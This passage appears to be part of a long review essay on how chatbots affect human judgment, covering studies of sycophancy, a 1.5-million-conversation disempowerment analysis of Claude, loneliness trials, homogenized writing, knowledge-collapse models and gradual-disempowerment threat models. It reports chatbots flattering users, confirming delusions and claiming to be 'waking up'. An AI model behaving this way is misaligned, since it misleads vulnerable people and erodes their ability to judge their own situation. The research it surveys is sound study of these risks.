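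The biggest weakness of these experiments is that nobody talked to a neutral chatbot, so the differences combine the effects of approval and criticism. Cheng and colleagues explain that readers often took neutral replies for approval. But Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with one whose validating language had been removed. Among 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot didn't make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two teams asked different questions, so the results don't strictly conflict. Still, some of the effect in the earlier experiments probably came from the critical chatbot persuading people that they were wrong.

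Participants in the earlier experiments called the approving chatbot objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. If Ines can't tell an impartial answer from a flattering one, she has no reason to discount the flattery.

### Where the loop can break

People may nevertheless discount flattery even when they can't identify it. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments and forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the task with a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. If people had simply taken these arguments at face value, those who leaned in opposite directions should have ended up further apart.

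Instead they ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the opposite. The chatbot's answers were slanted but still contained facts and objections that users had missed, and on tasks with a correct answer, users became slightly more accurate. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, users' views converged less, but they still didn't end up further apart than those of people without a chatbot. Frequent AI users seemed to resist flattery better than others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that exposure weakens judgment, but they may have been different to begin with. The results may also not apply to personal advice, since few people are as attached to a stock market forecast as Ines is to being a good friend.

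The same experiment suggests the loop may stop at its first step. Users found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less keen to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann found no trend towards more sycophancy across 102 other models from 17 companies. Anthropic says sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next.

Ibrahim and colleagues, however, let 500 people discuss a personal problem with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easy to talk to, but were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. The two findings are compatible if people want some approval but not unlimited approval, since Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary flattery with exaggerated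 flattery, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues compared approval with its absence. Ratings would then make chatbots more agreeable only up to a certain level, although that level could already be high enough to do harm.

Developers can also intervene. Cheng and colleagues cite a BBC report that OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 after complaints that it was dangerously sycophantic. But public complaints work best against flattery crude enough to be embarrassing, and Ines's chatbot may never be that crude.

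### A study of 1.5 million conversations

Experiments show what flattery can do, but not how often conversations go badly outside the laboratory. The largest study of that question, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), covers 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values.

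All three could happen to Ines in one evening. The chatbot might tell her that her friend is jealous of her career, which it can't know. It might say that ambitious people owe nobody an apology, and she might come to believe it, even though she has always put friends first. Then it might draft a distant reply that she sends unchanged and the next morning doesn't recognise as her own.

Disempowerment under this definition differs from a loss of autonomy in two ways. It depends on outcomes rather than abilities, so someone who loses a skill isn't disempowered unless she needed it to see her situation accurately or act on her values. It also includes any false belief, so Ines would be slightly disempowered if the chatbot misinformed her by mistake about her landlord's notice period.

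Transcripts don't usually show a user's real values or what she did next, so Sharma and colleagues measured the *potential* for disempowerment, or whether a conversation is of a kind that could lead to it. They compare this to a visit to a doctor, which has such potential even if the doctor serves the patient well, because the doctor controls the patient's prescriptions and shapes how he understands his illness.

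A small Claude model first removed conversations where the question hardly arises, such as most requests for code, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. For beliefs, a mild case might be failing to correct a wrong statistic, and a severe one confirming a user's delusion about a government plot. For value judgments, a user asking whether they are a good person counted as moderate, and trusting only the AI's ethical guidance as severe. Another program grouped summaries of the conversations so that the researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's chats. The table shows roughly how common each level was.

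| Potential for distorted | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software. Claude most often put users' beliefs at risk by validating what they already thought, sometimes with words like "CONFIRMED", and less often by making things up. When the risk was to users' actions, Claude had usually written a complete script, such as a message to a partner, that the user seemed to send as written. Users mostly asked for these responses, with questions like "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?"

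### Rare conversations and many users

Sharma and colleagues assume 100 million chatbot conversations a day. At a rate of 1 in 1,300, about 76,000 of these would have severe potential to distort beliefs. This calculation applies Claude's rate to other chatbots, whose users and habits differ.

We also can't tell from the rate how many people are affected, because the researchers looked at each conversation separately. If severe cases were spread evenly, someone with 20 conversations a week would have a better than even chance of at least one within a year. They are probably not spread evenly, and most may involve people who are in distress or who talk to Claude about their relationships every night. Far fewer people would then be affected, each of them far more often. That would matter more for the boiling frog argument, which depends on losses building up in the same person.

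Rare events are also hard to count accurately. Opus's rating was within one level of a human's in more than 95% of test cases, but this measure counts a moderate case rated as severe as a success. If Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 3,000 as severe (a hypothetical figure), such mistakes would make up over 40% of the severe cases involving beliefs. The first filter leads to undercounting, because it discards about a tenth of the conversations that should have gone to Opus.

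None of these figures is a count of people harmed. A user who asks whether to leave her husband and gets a firm yes may have decided months ago, and the advice may be good. The researchers also looked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as a user who regretted sending a message and wrote "it wasn't me". They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgments. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice don't usually go back to tell it. But the signs come only from what users typed, and nobody checked what had happened in their lives.

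Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the rise, because the share also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as models made fewer obvious mistakes, users may have had less reason to rate ordinary conversations, leaving a larger proportion of personal ones in the sample. The study didn't follow individuals, so the share could have risen without anyone becoming more dependent.

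Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to others. When there were signs that they had acted against their values, their ratings fell well below average. But users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations highly, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Ratings therefore reflect the mistakes users regret but not the ones they don't notice, and a developer who trained on them would reward the errors that users are least able to detect.

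It is less clear that training does this. In a separate test, the researchers wrote 360 conversations designed to lead a model to take over the user's judgment, generated up to 32 answers to each, and had one of Anthropic's preference models choose among them. The answers it chose were about as disempowering as the answers overall. This suggests that the tuning step, at least at Anthropic, does little to either worsen or correct the problem.

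### Weeks of talking to a chatbot

Several teams have followed people for weeks to see whether chatbots make them lonelier or more dependent. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so a holiday or a change of season could explain both changes.

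Participants who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers allowed for how they had started. This is the most alarming result, but participants chose how long to talk, and people having a bad month may talk more. The conditions that the researchers assigned at random had mixed effects. People told to discuss personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those free to discuss anything, but less dependent. Talking by voice seemed better than typing, though the advantage shrank among heavy users.

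Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, controlled the chatbot's personality more precisely by adjusting a model's internal activity to make it anything from cold and formal to eager for friendship. Over four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday. People liked moderately warm versions best. At first they found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but boredom weakened the loop, and by the twentieth session the gap had fallen to 4 points.

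People were sadder when conversations with the warm versions ended, and this sign of attachment grew stronger over the month even as they enjoyed the conversations less. The researchers compare this to habits in which people keep wanting something they like less and less. The comparison may be too strong, because most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and people are often a little sad when a daily routine ends. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for mental or social health. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they had become steadily more relationship-seeking, so chatbots may be getting warmer even if they aren't getting more sycophantic.

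Ibrahim and colleagues ran the most direct test of how flattery affects people over time. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either used no AI or had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot about things like ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent as much time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think feeling effortlessly understood by the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends.

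This is a small loss that people could easily miss. But the change in whom people wanted to ask for advice appeared early and then persisted, so it looks more like a one-time shift than a gradual one. The evidence on whether effects grow over time is also inconsistent. People felt increasingly understood by the chatbot in this trial, but that feeling declined in the British one.

Two trials of companion chatbots, which developers design for friendship, are more encouraging. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session for a week. Loneliness also fell in the control group, but on most days it was lower among people who had just used the chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people talked to a companion for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks while others played word games. The companion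 had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. After one week and again after two, its users reported a stronger desire to connect with other people. This could reflect a healthy interest in company, or the chatbot may have left them wanting something it couldn't provide.

### "Waking up" and other severe cases

The averages in these trials could hide serious harm to a few people. Schneider describes how ChatGPT told some users in early 2025 that it was "waking up". In these cases the loop ran inside a single conversation and needed no retraining. ChatGPT's claim was poor evidence for or against AI consciousness, because a chatbot that mirrors its users tends to confirm whatever they hope or fear.

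Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. In most conversations with serious potential to distort beliefs, the story grew as the user built on each confirmation. Some users came to see themselves as prophets, and others thought their families or the intelligence services were stalking them. In one group of about 50 cases, users appeared to act on such beliefs, which included theories about AI consciousness and corporate abuse similar to those in Schneider's emails. People sent confrontational messages, ended relationships and lost money, and most of them went on believing.

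Families have also sued AI companies after teenagers who had confided in chatbots killed themselves. Courts have to test these allegations, and individual cases make it hard to tell what a chatbot caused. About 1 in 300 of the Claude conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of abuse or suicidal thoughts. Some of these people would come to harm whatever the chatbot said, and Fang and colleagues cite earlier research in which chatbots seemed to help prevent suicide. Sharma and colleagues note that someone in acute danger needs help to stay safe before she needs help to clarify her values, so it would be a mistake to treat every such conversation as a matter of autonomy.

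Cases like these are the strongest reason to take sycophancy seriously, but they escalate too quickly to be examples of the gradual influence that the boiling frog argument describes. A company could prevent all of them, and its AI could still make Ines a little surer each year that her friends are unreasonable.

### One-sided friendship

Schneider argues that friendship with a chatbot invites misplaced trust. We trust a close friend's advice partly because she knows us and has something to lose if it goes wrong. A friend who tells Ines to apologise risks an argument with her, and that risk makes the advice worth hearing. A chatbot can sound just as caring, but it loses nothing if Ines gets angry.

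The experiments support Schneider only in part. In the British trial, people felt closer to the warm versions and relied on them slightly more, but didn't find them more helpful. When Cheng and colleagues made replies sound warm and human, readers were no more convinced that they themselves were in the right. Agreement changed their judgment, whatever the tone. Friendship may have its effect earlier, by making people want to bring their problems to the chatbot.

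For someone with no friend to call late at night, the alternative to a chatbot is talking to nobody. A companion that eases their loneliness for an evening may be a clear gain, and a slightly lower opinion of human conversation would do them little harm if they rarely have any. The trials can't settle this, because they mostly recruited from the general public. In the study by Fang and colleagues, for example, more than half of the participants were married or in a relationship. Defenders of AI companions can fairly say that nobody has yet properly tested them on the people who need them most.

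Critics can answer that isolated people also have nobody to contradict a flattering chatbot. But a chatbot can be warm without always agreeing, as the experiment on tone suggests. A companion could ask a lonely man about his day and still tell him he owes his sister an apology.

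## How effects on many people combine

A chatbot's slight bias against rent control may make little difference to Ines, who has only one vote and might have cast it the same way regardless. But if the chatbot advises millions of people, the same bias could determine whether her city has rent control.

Suppose a million voters are each equally likely to support or oppose rent control. Unrelated influences, such as a neighbour's remark or a bad experience with a landlord, push some voters one way and some the other, and mostly cancel out. The number of supporters will typically differ from half a million by only about 500. If a chatbot then makes every voter one percentage point less likely to support rent control, the policy loses about 10,000 supporters, although no voter could detect such a small change in herself.

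Here the effects add up across people, whereas in the accumulation premise they add up within one person over time. An influence that fades in a month can still affect an election if it is present on polling day, but it has to push most people the same way. If ten popular chatbots had unrelated slants, those slants would partly cancel out, just as the neighbours' remarks do. The combined effect therefore depends heavily on how similar the models are and how similar they make their users.

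### Sameness in writing and ideas

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a computing conference, reviews several experiments in which AI made people's work more similar. Doshi and Hauser found that people who received story ideas from a model wrote better stories, but the stories were more alike. Padmakumar and He found a similar effect in argumentative essays, and Anderson and colleagues found it in brainstorming.

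In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) tested which kind of AI help makes people's metaphors more alike. Native and non-native English speakers made up metaphors. Some worked alone, some received metaphors from an AI, and some thought of their own and let the AI help explain them. A program converted each metaphor into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close it was to the average of the others. Higher figures in the table mean the metaphors were more alike.

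| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI helps explain the metaphor | 0.426 | 0.409 |
| AI suggests the metaphor | 0.457 | 0.451 |

People who thought of their own metaphors lost little variety, although their explanations became more alike after AI polished them. When the AI suggested the metaphors, variety fell across the whole group, and the extra variety that non-native speakers had brought was no longer detectable. Yet readers rated the people who used the AI's ideas as more creative. Each writer therefore has a reason to accept its suggestions, even if an editor selecting from all the writers then has less variety to choose from.

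Uniform answers from chatbots are more of a concern when a question has many good answers than when it has one correct answer, such as the right dose of a drug. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) found in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* that leading models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones.

Models from different companies also seem to change writing in similar ways. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it. The researchers asked small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to revise the same drafts using the same comments. The students' changes were fairly small and varied, whereas the models made larger changes that mostly went in the same direction,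 regardless of company, even when told to correct only grammar. Some of the models' edits altered the argument, for instance by making an essay more favourable to the cars. If models' political slants are as similar as their edits, those slants won't cancel out, though the researchers didn't test this.

Some well-known evidence that AI models give similar answers is weaker than it looks. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues warned of an "Artificial Hivemind" after asking 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor about time. They reported that the answers formed two clusters, one about rivers and one about weaving. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but many rarer choices also appeared, including pickpockets, glaciers and trains. Time was also one of the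 least varied of the 12 topics tested, and different prompts produced more varied answers. Nobody had asked people the same question, and many of them might also say that time is a river. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some unusual sameness remains after their corrections.

Studies of online forums have a different problem. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) reanalyzes six million Reddit comments that had seemed to show conservatives, but not liberals, becoming more alike after ChatGPT's release. When every comment was replaced with a random one of similar length, 81% of the difference between the two groups remained, so the measure had mostly been tracking comment length. Better measures showed that the two groups had grown more like each other between 2019 and 2022, and that this convergence had stopped before ChatGPT appeared.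 The experiments are therefore better evidence than the forum studies that AI makes writing more alike, but they can't show how much it has done so outside the laboratory.

### When models learn from AI-written text

Sameness could also reinforce itself. People publish text online that they wrote with AI, later models learn from it, and the next users get a narrower range of suggestions. Schneider's vicious circle of distorted information would work the same way.

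The first step has begun. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI writes all or part of about 9% of American news articles. Abdulhai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote or heavily edited 21% of the peer reviews for a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. They found that scores in these reviews were a point higher on average, and that the reviews put less weight on a paper's clarity and significance. The reviewers who used AI may have been more lenient anyway. But if researchers start writing papers to suit such reviews, AI will influence people who never use it.

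There is less evidence for the last step. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained repeatedly on their own output gradually lose the rarer parts of the original data. Developers can avoid this by keeping older human writing and selecting what they add to it.

In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues mathematically model the loop in which an AI system learns from people's beliefs and people then learn from the system. If the system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data improves people's eventual beliefs across a broad range of conditions. Systems that specialise in one place or topic do improve these beliefs, and replacing them with a single global system leaves people worse informed about at least one thing. This gives some support to the worry about a few dominant models, although it doesn't show how large the effect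 would be in practice.

### The "knowledge collapse" reports

In October 2026 journalists warned of a global "knowledge collapse", in articles such as Cawley's *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity* (2026). Their reports were based on *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), which measures how varied chatbots' answers are but does not model a collapse. The term "knowledge collapse" comes from an earlier paper by Andrew Peterson, who used it for a future in which people get their knowledge through AI that passes on an ever narrower set of views.

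Wright and colleagues asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, wording each request in 200 ways. They split the answers into about 70 million claims and grouped together claims that meant the same thing. If *p* is the share of claims that fall into a given group, a model's score on a topic is

exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*),

where the sum runs over all the groups. The score is the number of equally common claims that would be just as varied. A model that made four claims equally often would score 4. If it made one of them 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, it would score only about 1.2.

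GPT-5, the most varied model, scored 2,621 on average, compared with 3,110 for the top 40 Google results, which were therefore 18.7% more varied. The press release that started the reports, the University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), reversed the comparison and called GPT-5's answers 18.7% less varied, when they were about 16% less varied.

The study also found that variety had grown substantially over three years in most families of models, which fits badly with the reports of a collapse. AI-written text was spreading online during the same period, so any feedback from it was too weak to prevent the improvement. Models that consulted web pages gave more varied answers than models working from memory, but Wright and colleagues warn that this advantage could disappear if AI comes to write most of the pages. For five of the eight countries they checked,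 answers about local subjects reflected the English Wikipedia more than the one in the local language.

These scores imply a collapse only if chatbot users come across less variety than they otherwise would. That may be false for an individual, because few people read 40 search results, and someone who opens only the first may learn less than someone who reads GPT-5's answer. It is more plausible for a whole population, because people who search the web open different links and can tell each other different things.

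### How shared knowledge could collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, February 2026) presents a model of how knowledge could collapse. It distinguishes general knowledge, such as how diseases work, from knowledge of a particular case, such as what is wrong with one patient. Good decisions need both. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about her patient and, as a by-product, adds a little to what her profession knows. If an AI tells her what is wrong with the patient, she can skip the work, and the profession loses her contribution. She has little reason to take this loss into account, because nearly all the benefit would have gone to other people.

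Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, give a simplified version in which the stock of general knowledge changes by the rule

next period's stock = (1 − *δ*) × this period's stock + *λ* × average effort.

Here *δ* is the share of knowledge that goes out of date and *λ* is how much each unit of effort adds. Effort depends on the stock of knowledge, since people who know little general medicine gain little from studying a patient closely.

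An invented example shows how this can produce a tipping point. Suppose a profession's knowledge can range from 0 to 100, a tenth of it goes out of date each year, and members together add 10 points a year as long as they think learning is worthwhile. At 100 the losses equal the gains, so knowledge stays there. Without AI, members stop learning if knowledge falls below 40. Good AI advice makes their own learning less valuable, so they stop below 70 instead. If a few bad years then bring knowledge down to 60, it declines towards zero, whereas without AI it would have recovered. If the AI becomes so good that members would stop learning even at 100, the decline starts without any bad years.

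Nobody in this model is deceived or irrational, and each person does better at first by using the AI. But general knowledge eventually disappears, and the AI's advice becomes useless to people who no longer understand their field well enough to apply it. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that society may be best off with AI of limited accuracy. The policy they derive, as summarised in Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), is a temporary moratorium on such AI while knowledge recovers, then a permanent cap on its accuracy. Better ways of sharing what people learn would also help, without the drawbacks of a cap.

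Kallel and El Louadi think this policy is politically infeasible. They also think the model's conclusion depends on how sharply people cut their effort when AI improves, which nobody has measured. If professional standards or curiosity keep people learning, knowledge may shrink without collapsing. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. This fits the model, but programmers may be working through the same problems in private chats, and some may be spending the time they save on harder problems.

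In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has only one generation of identical people at a time. Real generations overlap, so younger people can learn from those who learned their trade before AI. Such teaching would slow a collapse, but would prevent one only if some of the young learned enough to teach the next generation.

The model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which is no longer true in mathematics. In a version where AI does add some, Acemoglu and colleagues find that knowledge never falls to zero, but it can still fall a long way unless AI is a perfect substitute for human learning. If AI becomes a perfect substitute, the stock of knowledge will be safe, but Hila's worry about engineers who copy formulas they don't understand will apply to everyone.

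### Small disruptions and a trigger

Other writers worry about harm to a society's institutions. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two ways AI could lead to human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. The decisive hypothesis is that an extremely powerful AI causes the catastrophe in one abrupt event. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller harms such as manipulation, false news, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs gradually weaken a society's resilience, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh calls this "a boiling frog scenario".

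For example, a country might have seen so many fake videos that its people no longer believe official announcements. Its banks all use similar AI systems to decide when to sell, and its electricity company has dismissed the staff who could run the grid by hand. The country copes with each of these problems for years. Then a storm cuts off the power in one region, and a rumour spreads that a large bank has failed. The government truthfully denies it, but nobody believes the denial, the banks' systems all sell at once, and the electricity company can't restore power quickly. Together, these failures do far more damage than the week of disruption the same storm would have caused ten years earlier.

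This country resembles a bridge with rusting bolts more than a pot of warming water, because daily life hardly changes before the storm. Resilience is hard to observe between shocks, but researchers could measure whether a society recovers from small ones more slowly than it used to. The hypothesis also requires damage to outpace repair, which isn't guaranteed. Small failures often prompt improvements, as when a bank run leads regulators to demand larger reserves.

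### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a process that needs no trigger. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people. In the United States, pay for work has stayed at about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. To grow, a company therefore has to attract workers and sell things that people want, even if benefiting them isn't its goal.

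If AI does the work more cheaply, the need for human workers shrinks. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to one that doesn't, so even managers who would rather keep people in charge feel pressure to drop the requirement. Young people who expect AI to take over a profession stop training for it, which makes the takeover more likely. A government that gets most of its money from taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. If AI also supplies much of a society's art and companionship, its culture depends less on what people make and say to one another.

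Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have a shrinking share of economic power and little say over the economy's direction. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction, even if no AI system ever rebels.

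Schneider's argument is about what happens in individual minds, so testing it takes different evidence from testing Kulveit's. In Kulveit's scenario, everyone could reason as well as they do now and see exactly what is happening, yet lose influence because nobody needs their work. Ines could also lose the ability to weigh evidence in a country where wages are high and elections are fair. A study showing that chatbots sharpen critical thinking would therefore count against Schneider's argument but barely affect Kulveit's. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is closer to Schneider's, since manipulation is one of the harms that weaken a society, but it also includes many harms that don't affect anyone's judgment. The arguments can support each other, because people who judge evidence badly will be worse at defending their institutions.

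### Can institutions adapt?

One objection to both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit is that societies respond to problems. Industrialisation brought dangerous factories and child labour, and over several decades people responded with trade unions, safety laws and wider voting rights. Voters could likewise tax AI companies and share out the money, or require that certain decisions be left to humans.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier reforms came when employers and governments needed workers. A strike hurts a factory owner only if it stops the factory. They also expect trouble in one system to spread to others, as when companies that profit from replacing people use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and so gain still more.

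The evidence for this reply is limited, because no country has yet had to treat its citizens well when hardly any of them were economically useful. Democracies spend large sums on pensioners, whose work they don't need, partly because pensioners vote, but the workers who pay for pensions also expect to draw them one day. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and most Norwegian adults still work. The objection is therefore strongest for laws that people pass early, while they can still strike and governments still depend on taxes from their pay.

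Critics can also point to the length of the causal chain. Kulveit and colleagues make six main claims, and if each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be only about a 26% chance that all six were true. Even a 26% chance of permanent disempowerment would be alarming, and the figure may be too low because some of the claims describe the world as it already is. Still, a long chain lets critics check the argument as events unfold. Early signs would include a lasting fall in the share of income that goes to workers and a growing share of taxes from companies with few employees. If AI spread widely for a decade and neither happened, the argument would look much weaker.

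### Is losing relative power bad?

Some people accept that humans may lose relative power but deny that this has to be bad. Luxembourg's citizens have a tiny share of the world's wealth and armed force, and live very well. Parents usually hope their children will one day run things without them. If AI systems peacefully and lawfully made everyone healthy and rich, it is not obvious what people would lose by owning a hundredth of a vastly larger economy. Some critics add that ordinary people had little control over their societies long before AI.

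Kulveit and colleagues answer that even if people were comfortable, humanity would have lost the ability to direct resources towards ends it chose. A hedonist wouldn't mind this as long as people were happy, but would still have a practical reason to worry. Luxembourg's safety depends on its neighbours keeping their agreements. People without power would likewise depend on the continued goodwill of AI systems or their owners, and could do little if that goodwill ended. A peaceful loss of power is therefore defensible only if the arrangement is secure, and it is hard to see what would secure it once people could not enforce it.

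### Giving AI tasks without letting it govern

People might try to stay in charge by letting AI complete tasks but never govern. This distinction is reasonable, since a passenger in a self-driving car trusts it with her life but still chooses where to go. It helps less against gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require anyone to decide that AI should govern. A finance minister might ask an AI to check the budget, the next minister might ask it to draft one, and a third might approve the draft unread because the last five were good. Each minister has given the AI a task, but by the end it is setting the country's taxes. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push even those who sincerely want people to stay in charge towards giving up control.

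A requirement that AI stay subject to democratic processes would be more useful for judging such a case. Voters can have the final say over the budget only if a new government could reject the AI's draft and write its own. The finance ministry would therefore need to keep some people who know how to write one.

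## Whether slow change is noticed and corrected

A finance ministry won't keep people who can write a budget unless somebody notices that AI has taken over the job. The detection premise is that people and societies notice changes like this too late because each step is so small. This premise combines a claim about perception with a claim about action, and one can be true without the other. For example, a minister might see that AI has taken over budget writing and still approve the next draft without reading it.

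### What the frogs did

In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz, who was trying to locate the soul, heated frogs in water. A frog whose brain he had removed sat still until it died, but an intact frog became restless at 25 °C. An 1873 account, quoted in Grist's *Turns out humans are not like slowly boiling frogs*, describes the intact frog as "vainly struggling to get out" before it died at 42 °C.

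Heinzmann in 1872 and Carl Fratscher in 1875 reported the result in the story, that normal frogs didn't try to escape if the water warmed slowly enough. Goltz had heated his water by almost 4 °C a minute, Heinzmann by less than 0.2 °C, and Fratscher by about 0.13 °C in two of his trials. In 1888 William Sedgwick attributed their disagreement with Goltz to these different rates.

Modern biologists mostly agree with Goltz. The zoologist Victor Hutchison, who studied how amphibians cope with heat, called the legend "entirely incorrect". He said that a frog in water warming by about 1 °C a minute becomes more and more active and eventually jumps out if it can. The legend is also wrong that a frog dropped into boiling water jumps out, because the water kills it.

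Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Camacho (2020), in *Effects of dehydration on thermoregulatory behavior and thermal tolerance limits*, warmed young bullfrogs in a dry container with a half-open lid, at rates from 0.17 to 0.87 °C a minute. All 15 fully hydrated frogs climbed out, at an average body temperature of 35.9 °C, about a degree below the temperature at which other hydrated frogs could no longer turn themselves over. The heating rate made no detectable difference. Heinzmann's rate was within the range they tested, although he used water. Fratscher's was slower than any they tested, so a frog might still fail to notice extremely slow heating.

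The researchers also dried out 15 frogs until they had lost a fifth of their weight. Eight stayed in the container and died, although frogs this dry can still move. Guevara-Molina and colleagues suggest that the frogs may have lost their sense of the danger, or may have stayed because a dehydrated frog in the wild is often better off hidden.

None of this settles the question about people, who can keep records and warn one another. But slow heating doesn't explain why most of these frogs died. Goltz's intact frog noticed the heat and couldn't get out, much like the resigned users Schneider describes. The dehydrated frogs may have been unable to judge the danger, and critics fear the same for people whose judgment weakens as they rely on chatbots.

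### Getting used to a change

People get used to some harmful changes. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, analysed 2.18 billion tweets from the continental United States. People tweeted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and time of year. But after a county had been unusually cold at the same time of year for about five years in a row, people there stopped remarking on it. They seemed to stop remarking on unusual heat even sooner, though that estimate is less precise. The pattern suggests that people judge what weather is normal by what they experienced two to eight years earlier.

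Extreme temperatures still worsened people's mood after five to ten years of exposure, according to Moore and colleagues, who measured mood from the wording of tweets that didn't mention the weather. They call this a "boiling frog" effect. When they applied their estimates to a high-emissions climate scenario, projected American temperatures rose far above the 1981–2010 average but stayed only slightly above what people would by then expect. In about a quarter of years, the projected weather was cooler than expected.

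This supports the detection premise, because it suggests that people can stop remarking on something that still hurts them. A student who takes a little longer each year to plan an essay might likewise come to think that essays simply take that long. But people tweet about what is new, and they may stop posting about heat they are still well aware of. Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* notes that the study doesn't show any effect on people's beliefs about climate change, since those come from many sources.

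Scientists discovered global warming from temperature records, not from people's complaints. There are few such records of how well people reason without help. The ten years of maths results from ALEKS are an exception, and they revealed a decline within three years of ChatGPT's release.

People can also respond less to a visible change when it happens slowly. *How to subsidize contributions to public goods* (Offerman and van der Veen, 2015) reports an experiment in which people could contribute to something that benefited their whole group. The researchers raised a subsidy for these contributions either quickly or gradually. Both methods had a modest effect when the subsidy rose to a moderate level. When it rose to a high level, the quick increase had a strong effect, but the gradual one still had only a modest effect.

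Because the final subsidy was the same size, this tests the effect of slow change more directly than the tweets do. However, these people were slow to take up a benefit, and they might have been more alert to a threat.

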